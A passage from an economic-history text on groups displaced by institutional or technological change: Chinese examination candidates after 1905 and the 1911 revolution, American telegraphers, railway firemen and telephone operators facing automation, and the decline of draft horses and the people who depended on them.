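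Candidates spent years memorising and writing about the Confucian classics. A family of five needed about 1.5 acres of land to support one candidate for the first exam, according to an estimate from one region, and 30 to 40% of households had that much. Clans sometimes paid for promising boys from poorer families. At least two million men registered for each round, and about 30,000 passed. If each attempt had a 1.5% chance of success, a man who tried ten times over about fifteen years had a 14% chance of passing. Examiners marked copies of the essays so that they could not recognise a candidate's handwriting. Historians have estimated that 40 to 60% of successful candidates came from families without a degree-holding father or grandfather.

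By 1900 many reformers blamed the examinations for China's military defeats, since candidates studied no science or engineering. In January 1904 the court approved a plan to phase the exams out over ten years. Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 made the change seem urgent to reformers, who attributed the victory to Japanese schools. On 2 September 1905 the Empress Dowager Cixi approved the immediate abolition of the exams at every level. According to the memorandum she endorsed, China had too little money for enough modern schools and no teachers for the new subjects.

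In 1906 the government made some arrangements for men who already held provincial or national degrees. It offered nothing comparable to men with only the first degree, or to the far more numerous men still studying for it. Families with money could adapt by sending their sons abroad, mostly to Japan, and the government gave returning students titles equivalent to the old degrees. Small farmers with clever sons lost the only route into office that they could afford.

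### Lost prospects and the revolution of 1911

Bai and Jia tested whether abolishing the exams pushed such people towards revolution. They measured lost prospects by the number of first-level passes the government allowed per million people in each of 262 prefectures. The quota of passes combined a number for each county with an extra number for the whole prefecture. Officials usually chose 8, 12, 15 or 20, based only roughly on size, and the quotas of 1873 stayed in force until the abolition. Two similar prefectures could therefore offer quite different chances of success.

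Their model of the decision to join a revolution can be written as

**gain from joining = share of others who join × ease of organising × (chance of rising after a revolution − chance of rising now) × income gap − cost**

Suppose a commoner would have a 10% chance of entering the elite after a revolution. Under the exams, his chance is 8% in a prefecture with a high quota and 3% in one with a low quota. If abolishing the exams cuts both to 2%, the improvement he could expect from a revolution grows from 2 to 8 percentage points in the high-quota prefecture and from 7 to 8 in the low-quota one. His incentive to revolt rises in both, but much more in the high-quota prefecture.

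Bai and Jia then traced the home prefectures of 1,277 people who joined six major revolutionary organisations between 1900 and 1906. In an average year, 16% of prefectures had at least one new member. After the abolition, the chance of having one rose by about 7.7 percentage points more in a prefecture with twice the quota per head of another, a difference nearly half the average. This estimate allows for population, location, urbanisation and trends within each province. In the yearly estimates in Bai and Jia's 2016 *Supplement to "Elite Recruitment and Political Stability"*, none from 1901 to 1904 differs reliably from zero. Among 92 counties in Guangdong, where records of revolutionaries go back to 1894, the quotas also mattered only after the abolition.

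Uprisings spread across China after a revolt in the city of Wuchang on 10 October 1911, and the last emperor abdicated the following February. Using a map in a Japanese newspaper of 3 November, Bai and Jia found that areas with twice the exam quota per head were about 5 percentage points more likely to have an early uprising, compared with an average probability of about 15%. This evidence is weaker because a single map allows no comparison with the years before 1905.

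The result probably does not reflect a local taste for rebellion or radical politics in places with high quotas. Quotas did not predict where the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement of mostly landless peasants, attacked in 1899–1901, or the party affiliations of members of the 1912 parliament.

Bai and Jia also used the number of small rivers as an instrument for quotas. Officials tended to form counties around small rivers, and each county received its own quota. Qingzhou and Xuzhou each had about 4 million people, but Qingzhou had 21 small rivers, 11 counties and a quota of 51.3 per million people, while Xuzhou had 18 small rivers, 8 counties and a quota of 41.8 per million. A second instrument was the change in each prefecture's exam results shortly before the government introduced quotas in the fifteenth century. Together, the instruments give an effect about twice as large as the simpler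 comparison. The rivers had no detectable link with transport, crops or climate, but extra counties also brought extra magistrates and county towns, and it is hard to rule out that these affected political organising.

The evidence on timing is weaker. The largest revolutionary group, the Revolutionary Alliance, was formally founded in August 1905, only weeks before the decree of 2 September ended the exams. A quarter of the members who joined that year did so before the decree. Quotas did not predict where these early members came from but did predict the origins of later ones, as the theory requires. However, the earliest members joined only in July, so this is weak evidence that quotas and recruitment were unrelated before the decree.

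### Whether the revolutionaries were failed candidates

Bai and Jia (2016) write that the patterns "appear most consistent" with harm to would-be elites. They considered three other explanations. If abolishing the exams had revealed a weakening state, tax revenue should have fallen more where quotas were high, but provincial taxes show no such pattern. If existing degree holders had led the resistance, prefectures with more senior graduates and officials should have produced more revolutionaries, but they did not once the first-level quota was taken into account. Students in Japan made revolution more likely in their home prefectures, but their effect was no greater after 1905 than before.

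There is also direct evidence that the old quotas lost their value. In 1904, prefectures with higher quotas per head produced clearly more newcomers to the political elite. By 1907, when foreign study counted instead, the relationship was half as strong and no longer statistically significant. Quotas also had less effect on revolutionary activity in prefectures with several dialects, where organising was harder.

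The membership lists record where revolutionaries came from but not whether they had sat the exams, so this evidence can't identify individual disappointed candidates. The median age of Alliance members was 24, about the average age of men with the first degree, so many could have been either candidates or recent graduates. Bai and Jia found biographies of 63 leaders. Of the 32 with only a traditional education, 12 joined before 1905 and 20 afterwards, while slightly fewer of the leaders with some modern education joined after 1905 than before. This is suggestive, but it concerns only a few dozen people prominent enough to have biographies.

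Hu Hanmin, a leader of the Nationalist Party, asked who would have followed the revolution if the exams had continued. According to Jia's lecture slides, Hu came from a poor family, passed the provincial exam in 1900 and joined the Alliance in 1905. His own career does not quite fit the theory, because he had already passed at the provincial level and had lost the chance to rise further, and the statistics show no separate effect for the prospects of men at that level.

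The small number of recorded revolutionaries also limits how much blocked ambition can explain. The 1,277 on record equal fewer than one in a thousand of the men who registered for a single round of exams. A small group can matter if it organises others, but soldiers began the Wuchang revolt, and resentment of the Manchu minority who ruled China had fed revolutionary groups since the 1890s. Some unrest may have targeted scholars. *The Making of Bad Gentry* connects the end of the exams with local government and protests against local elites between 1902 and 1911.

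### Why the outcomes differed

Samurai already had privileges, while most Chinese examination candidates only hoped for them. The gentry and their immediate families, about 2% of the population, are therefore closer counterparts of the samurai. Many of them also adapted, by sending their sons to study abroad, and some samurai fought a war against their government. This comparison doesn't support the conclusion that Japan's displaced elite adapted while China's rebelled.

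The reforms also improved commoners' prospects in Japan but worsened them in China. Japan abolished a hereditary privilege, so commoners could now become officers and officials, while China replaced an examination that had been open to commoners with training that few could afford. China also had two million men who had invested in qualifying for office, a group with no equivalent in 1870s Japan.

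Literacy alone cannot explain the samurai's success, because China's examination candidates were at least as well educated. Samurai families also had the advantage of being able to move into the schools that trained people for the new posts. Ottoman calligraphers similarly kept their work when lithography required it. Connections helped at the start, since the early Meiji government appointed officials through informal contacts with its leaders, who were samurai. Connections explain less about later decades, when men whose fathers had not belonged to the elite entered it through secondary schools.

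The bonds samurai received as compensation probably mattered less than the growth of the state. They gave families time to adjust, but the poorest received little to live on, and the largest rebellion came after the payments had been settled. New ministries, courts, schools and armed forces offered samurai work similar to what they had done before. There is no comparison group of samurai who received no bonds or who faced a shrinking government, so this ranking is a judgement. China was also building schools and a modern army after 1905, but examination candidates had barely six years before the dynasty fell.

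Speed may have been as important as any of these. Japan took seven years to end the samurai's income and offered a voluntary exchange first, while China cancelled its exams a year and a half into a ten-year plan. Ending the exams more slowly would have let older candidates finish and younger ones prepare for something else. But it would also have kept China training officials in the classics until about 1914, and the dynasty's other enemies might have moved against it before then.

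## Telegraph and telephone operators, 1870–1970

Samurai and Chinese examination candidates could blame a government for their losses, but American telegraph operators worked mostly for private companies. They were paid for their skill in Morse code. An operator sent a message by tapping out each letter on a key as short and long signals, and a second operator at the other end listened to the clicks and wrote down the words. Beginners could learn the alphabet in weeks, but keeping up with a busy line took years of practice.

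The teleprinter let telegraph companies send messages without operators who knew Morse code. A typist entered the message on a keyboard, and a machine at the other end printed it. Companies began using teleprinters on busy lines in the 1910s, and by the 1930s the machines carried most telegrams. The companies often hired women as typists and paid them less than Morse operators. Many more people could type than could read Morse by ear, so a typist who asked for higher pay was easier to replace than a Morse operator.

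### Two strikes before the teleprinter

The commercial operators, who sent telegrams for the public, had already lost two national strikes by then. The first began on 19 July 1883, mainly against Western Union, which had absorbed its chief rivals two years earlier. Operators complained of long hours and falling pay. Their union, the Brotherhood of Telegraphers, asked for a 15% pay rise, an eight-hour day, extra pay for Sundays and equal pay for women. Western Union refused to deal with the union and kept the main lines open with supervisors and operators who stayed at work. The union had little money to support its members and gave up in mid-August. Operators who wanted their jobs back had to promise to leave the union. A Senate committee on labour disputes heard from the strikers that summer, but Congress passed no law to help them.

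The second strike, against Western Union and its smaller competitor, Postal Telegraph, spread across the country in August 1907. The Commercial Telegraphers' Union wanted higher pay, shorter hours and an end to the rule that operators supply their own typewriters. The union called off the strike in November without an agreement, after a financial panic had reduced business.

The teleprinter cannot explain the operators' defeats in 1883 and 1907, because no machine could yet do most of their work. In the bargaining formula, their skill was still worth a lot to Western Union, but their outside option was poor because there were few other telegraph companies to work for. They could not hold out for long, and the company could find people who had learned Morse on the railways. Western Union set up its own employees' association in 1918. Independent unions won recognition there only after Congress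 banned company-controlled unions in 1935, when typists were already doing most of the work.

### Why railway telegraphers were stronger

Railway telegraphers used the same code, but they also passed on the orders that kept trains from colliding. In small towns the telegrapher was often also the station agent, who sold tickets and handled freight. Their union, the Order of Railroad Telegraphers, was founded in 1886 and had contracts with many railways by the First World War.

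Federal law then strengthened the union's position. The Railway Labor Act of 1926 set out a sequence of negotiation, mediation and voluntary arbitration for disputes over new contracts. If these failed, the president could appoint an emergency board to investigate, which postponed any strike. According to the National Mediation Board (1963), the agency that administers the Act, amendments in 1934 protected the right to organise and let workers choose their union by secret ballot. A railway then had to deal with the union they chose.

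In 1936 the main railways and unions also agreed on how to compensate workers harmed by mergers. A worker moved to a worse job could keep the old rate of pay for up to five years. A worker who lost their job could receive an allowance for up to five years or take a lump sum.

The union legally represented a class of jobs rather than workers with a particular skill, so it could keep bargaining for station agents and signal-tower staff after railways stopped using Morse. But a railway could move the work into another union's class. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Transportation-Communication Employees Union v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.* (1966), telegraphers on the Union Pacific commonly sent waybills and similar documents by telegraph before 1952. The railway then brought in office machines and gave the work to clerks. A federal adjustment board ruled that the telegraphers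 were entitled to the jobs and ordered the railway to pay them. The Supreme Court held that the board had to settle both unions' claims in one proceeding, which left the telegraphers without a final ruling fourteen years after the change.

### The demand for a veto

The union's hardest fight was with the Chicago and North Western, a railway with about 10,000 miles of line in nine states. Its builders had put stations seven to ten miles apart so that farmers could drive a wagon there and back in a day. By the 1950s cars and trucks had taken much of the traffic. New managers took over in 1956, when the railway was close to bankruptcy, and began assigning one agent to two or more stations. In South Dakota, state regulators found that agents at 69 one-man stations averaged 59 minutes of work a day, and ordered the railway to abolish 53 of the full-time posts.

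In December 1957 the union demanded a rule that the railway could not abolish any post without the union's agreement. Under the bargaining formula, a pay claim would only have divided the value of an agent's work to the railway, which was very little when the agent worked an hour a day. A veto would have made the railway keep paying for the post anyway. The railway replied that the law did not oblige it to discuss such a rule, and went to court to stop the strike the union had called for August 1958.

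The case reached the Supreme Court as *Order of Railroad Telegraphers v. Chicago & North Western Railway Co.* (1960). The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 barred federal courts from forbidding strikes that grew out of a labour dispute, which it defined to include any controversy over conditions of employment. The Court ruled five to four that a dispute over whether jobs would continue met this definition, so no court could permanently forbid the strike. Justice Hugo Black wrote that if the law encouraged waste on the railways, changing it was up to Congress.

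The decision gave the union the right to bargain and strike for a veto, but not the veto itself. Justice Tom Clark, dissenting, saw no real difference, because he thought a strike would be "the death knell of the railroad". The railroad survived a strike, and the right to strike for a veto turned out to be weaker than a veto.

The victory also came late. The law kept the existing contract in force during the dispute, but the railway went on abolishing telegraphers' posts. It cut 505 between 1956 and 1959 and another 100 in 1960 and 1961, according to figures in Emergency Board No. 147's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1962), so five sixths of the cuts came before the Supreme Court ruled.

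The union may have missed a better settlement by holding out. According to a second dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court, the railway suggested during mediation in 1958 that it limit the number of posts it abolished each year and pay extra unemployment benefits, but the union refused to discuss either. The union later told the emergency board that some of the railway's approaches had seemed to require it to drop its demand first. By 1962 the railway opposed any annual limit.

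### A guarantee on one railway and not another

In October 1961 the same union won something close to its aim from the Southern Pacific. The railway agreed to cut at most 20 telegraphers' posts a year, 2% of a base of 1,000, and never faster than telegraphers retired, resigned or died. Only about 950 posts existed when the two sides signed. That was already two and a half years' worth of cuts below the base, so the railway could make no ordinary cuts until 1964. The main exception was for posts replaced by centralised traffic control, which might remove about 60.

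The union wanted the same terms from the North Western. Emergency Board No. 147, a three-member panel that President Kennedy appointed in April 1962, rejected both this formula and the veto. The board pointed out that the Southern Pacific had given up little, since that railroad had already closed 160 stations and did not plan to close many more. The Southern Pacific earned about $50 million a year, and telegraphers were 2.6% of its staff, compared with 7.2% at the North Western. Restoring the posts abolished since December 1957 would have cost the North Western about $3.85 million a year, more than its 1961 profit of $3.03 million.

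The board also examined why 671 telegraphers had left the North Western's telegraph jobs between December 1957 and September 1961. It found that 276 had retired, 270 had resigned, some by not turning up when called, and 52 had died. The railway had dismissed the rest or moved them to other work. It had not formally laid off anyone, and it had hired almost 200 new telegraphers. But agents often had to move to another town to keep working, and in one state many got less than two hours' notice of when their posts would end.

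Most of those who resigned seemed to have found reasonable work, though a few were unemployed and others had become janitors, an apprentice barber and a part-time bartender. The railway had traced these people itself and had an interest in finding them well off. The board still concluded that the changes had caused substantial, though mostly temporary, hardship and that the railway should have done more to ease it. It recommended advance notice, income protection and help with moving costs.

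### The strike of 1962

The telegraphers, about 7% of the workforce, went on strike on 30 August 1962 and shut down the whole railway for 30 days. On 17 September President Kennedy (1962) urged both sides by telegram to let a panel settle the remaining issues and to restart the trains. Both sides agreed on 28 September, and the arbitrators ruled on 8 October. The railway's chairman and the union's president, George Leighty, each had a seat on the panel, so the third member, the arbitrator Sylvester Garrett, in effect decided the outcome.

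The railway could abolish a post once it had given the union 90 days' notice and discussed the decision. Displaced telegraphers would receive 60% of their annual earnings for up to five years, according to Time's *An End to Featherbedding*. Relief telegraphers, who filled in wherever the railway needed them, were guaranteed 40 hours' pay a week. The railway could lay off those hired before 15 June 1962 only after another 90 days' notice and further talks.

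The strike probably added little to these terms, because the emergency board had recommended most of them in June and the railway had long said it was willing to discuss such protection. The strike may have helped people who had already lost their posts, since several of the benefits applied to them and the board had left that question to negotiation. Time called the result "a stunning setback" because the union had been demanding a veto on 33 other railways. But the immediate danger to the telegraphers still working on the North Western was small, because the railway planned to keep all but about 70 of them.

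### Firemen on diesel locomotives

Locomotive firemen had a stronger union position and kept their jobs longer. On a steam engine, the fireman fed the fire and watched the boiler. A diesel has neither, but a national agreement of 1937 kept firemen on most diesels as assistants and lookouts. On 2 November 1959, the railways demanded the right to decide when to use firemen on freight and yard diesels. Horowitz notes in *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads* that the demand did not cover passenger trains.

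A presidential commission, with five of its fifteen members from the unions, spent more than 13 months on the dispute and concluded in February 1962 that most freight and yard diesels did not need firemen. The unions rejected its report. By July 1963 a national strike was close, and Kennedy set up a committee to review the facts. Its members included Leighty, whose own union had lost its claim to a veto less than a year earlier.

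On 28 August 1963 Congress forbade the strike and required arbitration. The railways and the unions each chose two of the seven arbitrators, and the president named the other three after the first four failed to agree on them. Time described it as the first arbitration Congress had imposed in peacetime. The award, in November, let the railways gradually remove firemen from most freight and yard crews. According to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), it included safeguards for the people affected and let the union choose up to 10% of crews to keep a fireman. The arbitrators rejected the common charge that firemen were paid to do nothing, finding that they did useful work but that trains could run safely and efficiently without most of them.

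Congress limited the award to two years because it was reluctant to replace collective bargaining. The union challenged the award in court and lost, and in November 1965 demanded many of the jobs back. By 1970 the railways had eliminated 18,000 firemen's jobs and saved more than $1 billion. About 20,000 firemen still worked on passenger, freight and yard locomotives. Emergency Board No. 177 recommended that the railways hire no more firemen under the old terms but keep the existing ones until they left or retired.

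The job then became training for locomotive engineers, as train drivers are called in America. An agreement described by the United Transportation Union, which the firemen's union had joined in 1969, required railways to prepare firemen for that promotion. In 1985, 26 years after the railways finished replacing steam with diesel, about 5,000 firemen's jobs remained. That year another presidential board recommended eliminating those too, again as people left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*.

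The firemen's power to stop the country's trains helped preserve their jobs, but it also gave Congress a reason to take away their right to strike over those jobs. The firemen also had political allies. Some states had "full-crew" laws that set a minimum number of workers on a train, and in 1970 the emergency board wanted the union to promise not to oppose the repeal of these laws. Handloom weavers asked Parliament for protection for half a century and never obtained a law like that.

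### Telephone operators and the dial

There were many more telephone operators, but they had far less protection. In 1920 the American telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators, nearly all women, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dial telephones let callers make local connections themselves, and in 1917 AT&T began recommending dial equipment to its regional companies for large cities.

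Feigenbaum and Gross treat the switch to dial telephones as a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers determine who is affected and when. Smaller cities usually switched entirely within a few minutes, and similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. The two economists searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates of these switches. They focused on about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

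A city's size explained far more about whether it switched to automatic exchanges than the state of its job market did. This makes the results more credible, because they would be misleading if AT&T had automated mainly where displaced women could easily find other jobs. Cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have switched by 1940, even after allowing for size and other differences. AT&T may have been readier to replace organised workers, but the difference is weak evidence of that because company-run unions had replaced independent ones by the early 1920s.

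Individual operators were hard to trace because most women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to link about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial service with operators in cities that did not, and also with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood. If those neighbours had done just as badly, the local economy would have been the cause rather than dial service.

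The switch pushed some existing operators into lower-paid work and others, especially older women, out of the workforce, while some found other jobs in the telephone industry. Many women of that time stopped working as they grew older anyway, which reduced the overall effect. The linked records cover only about one operator in six. Feigenbaum and Gross adjust for age, marriage and children, but family trees may still underrepresent women without descendants, who probably included many of those with long careers.

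The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80% soon after a city switched to dial service, but young women entering work found other jobs. Some became typists and secretaries at similar pay, and others worked in restaurants for less. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The limited wage data show no clear fall in young women's pay. Recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, so it depended on other employers wanting the same workers.

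### The operators' political voice

In April 1919 telephone operators in New England stopped most of the region's service for nearly a week and won a pay rise. But a second strike there failed in 1923, and AT&T's use of company-run unions left operators with no independent organisation when dial telephones began to spread.

They also had little influence in elections. Women throughout the country won the vote in 1920, but the voting age was 21, and census figures in Feigenbaum and Gross imply that about two operators in five were younger than that. Most of the others were in their early twenties and would soon leave the job. Turnover reached 40% a year, so operators had little time to build an organisation or develop an interest in protecting their jobs.

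High turnover also made telephone operators easy to replace quietly. If 40% left every year and the company hired nobody, only 36 of every 100 would remain after two years. A city's switch to dial took two to three years to prepare, so managers could have made many of the job cuts without dismissing anyone. On the North Western, where about 9% of telegraphers left each year, 83 of every 100 would have remained after two years under the same policy.

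Automation was also slow at the national level. The number of operators in the industry rose to 182,000 in 1930 and was still 153,000 in 1940, because long-distance calls and many smaller places needed them. AT&T replaced its last manual exchange only in June 1978, according to a related study by Feigenbaum and Gross. Congress had held hearings on technological unemployment forty years earlier, but operators had no equivalent of the railways' emergency boards, where a union could force a hearing of its case.

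### What law and organisation preserved

Commercial and railway telegraphers both started with Morse, so the contrast between them suggests that law and organisation mattered more than the skill. The comparison is imperfect because railway telegraphers could also stop trains. Comparing two railways, the North Western and the Southern Pacific, is more informative. The same union, bargaining under the same law, won near-permanent jobs from one and only notice and money from the other. The results differed largely because of how much each railway could afford and how many posts it still wanted to abolish.

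Legal rights allowed the railway unions to take part at every stage and gave them seats on the bodies that judged them. But none of the presidential boards accepted that a union should be able to keep a post the railway did not need. The boards mostly changed how quickly jobs disappeared and who paid for it. On the North Western, displaced telegraphers could draw an income for up to five years. Firemen, who had held a national strike, still had some of their jobs more than two decades after the award of 1963. Dockers and newspaper printers obtained similar guarantees.

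Seniority protected railway workers who already had jobs, whereas among telephone operators the existing workers lost most. Newcomers to the railways bore more of the loss because posts disappeared as their holders left. The telegraphers' union told the emergency board that it also had a duty to the workers who would later replace its members, but its settlement on the North Western gave those future workers little. New firemen had better prospects after 1972 because their job now led to another skill that the railways still needed.

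## Draft animals and the people who depended on them, 1900–1970

American railways cut their telegraph staff mainly by not replacing people who left, and farmers got rid of their horses in a similar way. Farms in the United States had a record 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million by 1960 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). Millions of people had made a living by driving, feeding or breeding these animals, or by farming with them. Economists often cite the horse as a warning about what machines might do to human workers, but what happened to these people is better evidence about political power because people, unlike horses, can organise and vote. The sharecroppers of the cotton South, about half of them Black and mostly unable to vote, were among the most dependent on the animals.

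### From growth to collapse

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines increased the demand for horses. Railways replaced stagecoaches, but horses still carried passengers and goods to the station. In Britain, the number of horses used in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. The National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War* puts Britain's total horse population at just over 1 million in 1811 and more than 3 million in 1901.

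The internal combustion engine then reversed the trend. *A Farewell to Alms* (Clark, 2006) gives 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. The 1901 figure may be somewhat high, because the museum's similar total includes racehorses and riding horses. A census found about 1.25 million in 1934 (Ashburton Guardian, *Fewer Horses*, 1935). Horses disappeared from the streets first. *Horses on Farms Today* (Evans, 1951) reports that they drew 77% of the vehicles entering the City of London in 1911 but less than 1% by about 1950. Farms in the United Kingdom still used 724,000 horses in June 1939 and 397,000 in June 1950, according to Hansard.

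American towns gave up horses before farms did. The number of horses and mules kept off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The first tractors were heavy machines that could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 could do both, and rubber tyres made tractors more useful for hauling in the 1930s. Tractors had already become cheaper during the farm slump after the First World War, when Henry Ford cut the price of his by more than half, to $395, according to Dahlstrom's *After the Tractor Wars*.

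The table gives census figures from Olmstead and Rhode for the whole country, with tractor ownership in four southern states for comparison.

| Year | US farms with a tractor | Farms with a tractor in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee | US farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of US farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 13.5% | 2.1% | 79.9% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 3.6% | 71.5% | 65% |
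| 1950 | 46.9% | 18.8% | 54.0% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72.3% | 47.2% | 30.6% | 97% |

Tractors supplied most of the power on American farms long before most farms had one. Many farmers bought a tractor for the heavy work and kept their horses for lighter jobs. In 1940, about four fifths of farms with a tractor also had horses or mules. By 1956, two thirds of the farms that still worked their animals used them fewer than ten days a year, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

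### The horse analogy

People now often argue that AI will do to workers what tractors did to horses, as Albrecht (2026) notes in *You are not a horse*. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, made the comparison in the 1970s about early computers and automatic switchboards.

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) used horses to criticise a measure of productivity. If the harvest stays constant while the number of horses falls, output per horse rises every year, even as tractors make each horse less worth keeping. In his chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), Leontief wrote more bluntly that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that humans would become less important to production just as horses had.

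In Clark's analogy, there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that wage "did not pay their feed", let alone the cost of breeding new horses. Economic theory implies that workers can find employment at some wage, but not that they can live on it.

Suppose a farmer spends $100 a year to keep a horse, $70 of it on feed and the rest on stabling, shoeing and care. Raising a replacement costs $120, and a horse works for twelve years, which adds $10 a year. While the horse's work is worth $140 a year, the farmer keeps it and breeds another. If a tractor can then do the same work for $105, the horse's work is worth at most $105. The farmer still gains by working the horse he has, but he would lose by raising its successor, which would cost $110 a year in all. Once better tractors can do the work for $80, he has no reason to keep even the old horse.

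As horses disappear, demand for feed falls, and cheaper feed slows this process but may not stop it. If feed drops to $50 a year, a horse costs $80 to keep and the farmer breaks even. But stabling and care still cost $30, so a tractor that does the work for $75 will replace the horse anyway. These other costs were large. Olmstead and Rhode cite official estimates that in 1944 tractors saved American farmers 940 million hours of fieldwork and 760 million hours of looking after animals. Commonweal also argues that smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor but not kept it out.

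Many of the last working horses became pet food. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms, mostly to feed dogs and cats. By 1956 the figure was 49%.

Clark gave two main reasons why unskilled people had not followed the horse. Their dexterity and ability to deal with other people were hard for machines to imitate, and falling birth rates had limited their numbers. He did not expect the first advantage to last. If computers kept getting cheaper, he thought, displaced workers might one day have to depend on charity. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in an essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, also say that people's desire for human contact will preserve some jobs. But they accept the warning about timing, since anyone who had judged the horse's prospects in 1900 by its record so far would have been badly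 wrong.

The analogy is much weaker for politics. In the bargaining formula, the horse had no outside option and its owner kept the whole surplus, so it had no bargaining power to lose. It owned no property to live on when its work lost value, and it could not vote for a pension, join a union or use family connections in government. Leontief acknowledged this limit. "Human beings are not horses," he wrote, because they can reason and vote, and he wanted them to use their votes to get shorter working hours and income support.

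The number of horses in the United States recovered to 5.3 million by 1999, nearly all of them kept for recreation. They survive because people enjoy keeping them, which gives them less security than a vote would.

### Teamsters and truck drivers

People who drove horses in American towns had a union, the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, which wagon drivers founded in 1903. It added chauffeurs to its name around 1910. Its membership grew from about 75,000 in 1933 to more than a million by the early 1950s, when hardly any members drove horses.

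Drivers' skill at managing a team of animals lost its value, but employers still needed people to drive trucks, load them and deliver goods, and cheaper transport created more of this work. Because the union organised people by job, not by the animals they used, it could keep representing drivers after trucks replaced wagons, just as the railway telegraphers' union could go on representing station agents after Morse code disappeared.

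Trucks may even have made drivers more powerful. Factories and shops came to rely on frequent deliveries, so drivers could stop a lot of business by striking. In 1934 strikes by truck drivers in Minneapolis halted most commercial deliveries in the city and won recognition for their union. In 1964 the Teamsters secured a national freight contract covering roughly 400,000 workers.

Ernest Bevin, a former cart driver, organised Bristol's carters in 1910, later led the Transport and General Workers' Union, and became Britain's foreign secretary in 1945.

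Most of the union's later members had never driven a wagon, so its growth does not show that the wagon drivers of 1910 did well. Stablemen, farriers and harness makers had skills of little use in a garage, and trucks did not create an equivalent job for each of them.

### The horse lobby

The horse's defenders had money and votes. The historian George Ellenberg describes their campaign in a chapter of *Mule South to Tractor South* (2007), which Miller reprints in *Book Review*. In October 1919, the US Department of Agriculture called a conference on farm power in Chicago. The "tractor men" and the "horse men" disagreed so strongly that they met separately on the first morning. The horse men founded the Horse Association of America soon afterwards. Breeders, vets, farriers and grain dealers supported it, and it raised more than $70,000 in its first eight months.

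Its secretary, Wayne Dinsmore, wanted the government to endorse horses. In 1921 a department official told the association that horses should keep an important place on farms. A study of 286 Midwestern farms had found that tractors were cheaper in 1920, when feed was expensive, but horses were cheaper the following year. Dinsmore issued a press release announcing that "big national authorities" had endorsed the horse without reservation. When tractor makers protested, the official said the claim was Dinsmore's interpretation. The department settled on the view that both horses and tractors had a place on the farm.

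Dinsmore then promoted the "big hitch", in which one man drove a larger team pulling heavier equipment. The association held 380 demonstrations in Iowa alone in 1927 and 1928, often with the help of government farm advisers. The big hitch was a practical way to save labour, but Ellenberg sees a fatal flaw in the strategy, because the association had accepted the tractor makers' test of efficiency, the area one person could work in a day. Manufacturers could always build a more powerful tractor, while a larger team needed more feed and care.

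The lobby won official studies, a favourable article in the department's yearbook and help with its demonstrations, but no limit on tractors. Some members of the public wanted stronger measures. An Ohio farmer proposed a punitive tax on tractors, and a Texas doctor wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that the government should destroy them all. Officials replied that farmers should choose their own equipment.

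The farmers who owned the horses were also the ones buying the tractors, whereas handloom weavers had faced mill owners who gained from their loss. A farmer who bought a tractor might regret its effect on the price of oats, but it saved him the work of feeding and grooming a team every day. Dinsmore attributed such purchases to laziness. Farmers would all have had to give up that convenience to protect the price of feed, and each would have preferred to let his neighbours make the sacrifice.

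### What farmers lost and kept

Ellenberg cites an estimate that draft animals once consumed 68% of the oats, 45% of the hay and 24% of the corn grown on American farms. The cropland used to grow their feed fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million by 1960.

Most of this feed had never been for sale, since 79 million of the 93 million acres fed animals on farms. Farmers suffered mainly because they now used the land to grow food and cotton for the market, or to feed cattle. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that the extra supply almost certainly lowered farm prices and increased the pressure for government help. The president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farm lobby, had seen the danger in the early 1920s and urged farmers to use more horses to improve the market for surplus grain. The newspaper editorial *Farmers Would Make a Mistake* called this advice a retreat from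 the age of machinery.

In 1933, Congress began paying farmers to plant less. Ellenberg notes that the policy unintentionally gave tractors another advantage. A farmer with a tractor could sell everything he grew on his permitted acres, while a farmer with horses had to feed them part of the crop.

American farmers kept federal support even as their numbers fell. About 30% of Americans lived on farms in 1920 and about 5% in 1970, when the federal government still paid farmers roughly $3.7 billion directly. Land gave the remaining farmers an income and a reason to organise. Each rural state had as many senators as each urban one, and many electoral districts gave rural voters extra weight until the Supreme Court intervened in the 1960s. As the number of farmers fell, each one also had more to gain from the same total subsidy.

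These farmers lost a market, but knowing how to run a farm remained valuable, so they are an imperfect example of a group whose skills lost their value. Those who had to leave farming did not share in the influence of those who stayed. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the work of about 1.7 million people a year, and that without tractors there would have been nearly a million more farms. Owners also did better than tenants and labourers. Mordecai Ezekiel, an economist in the Roosevelt administration, wrote that farm owners had dominated the early crop programmes although they made up less than half of the people in agriculture.

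### Mules, sharecroppers and the cotton picker

Southern cotton farmers worked with mules. According to a government study of farms around Belton, South Carolina, in 1918, human labour accounted for nearly 38 cents of every dollar spent on growing crops and mule labour for another 21. Farms did best with 20 to 23 acres for each mule. Small farms could therefore compete if they had the right amount of land for each mule.

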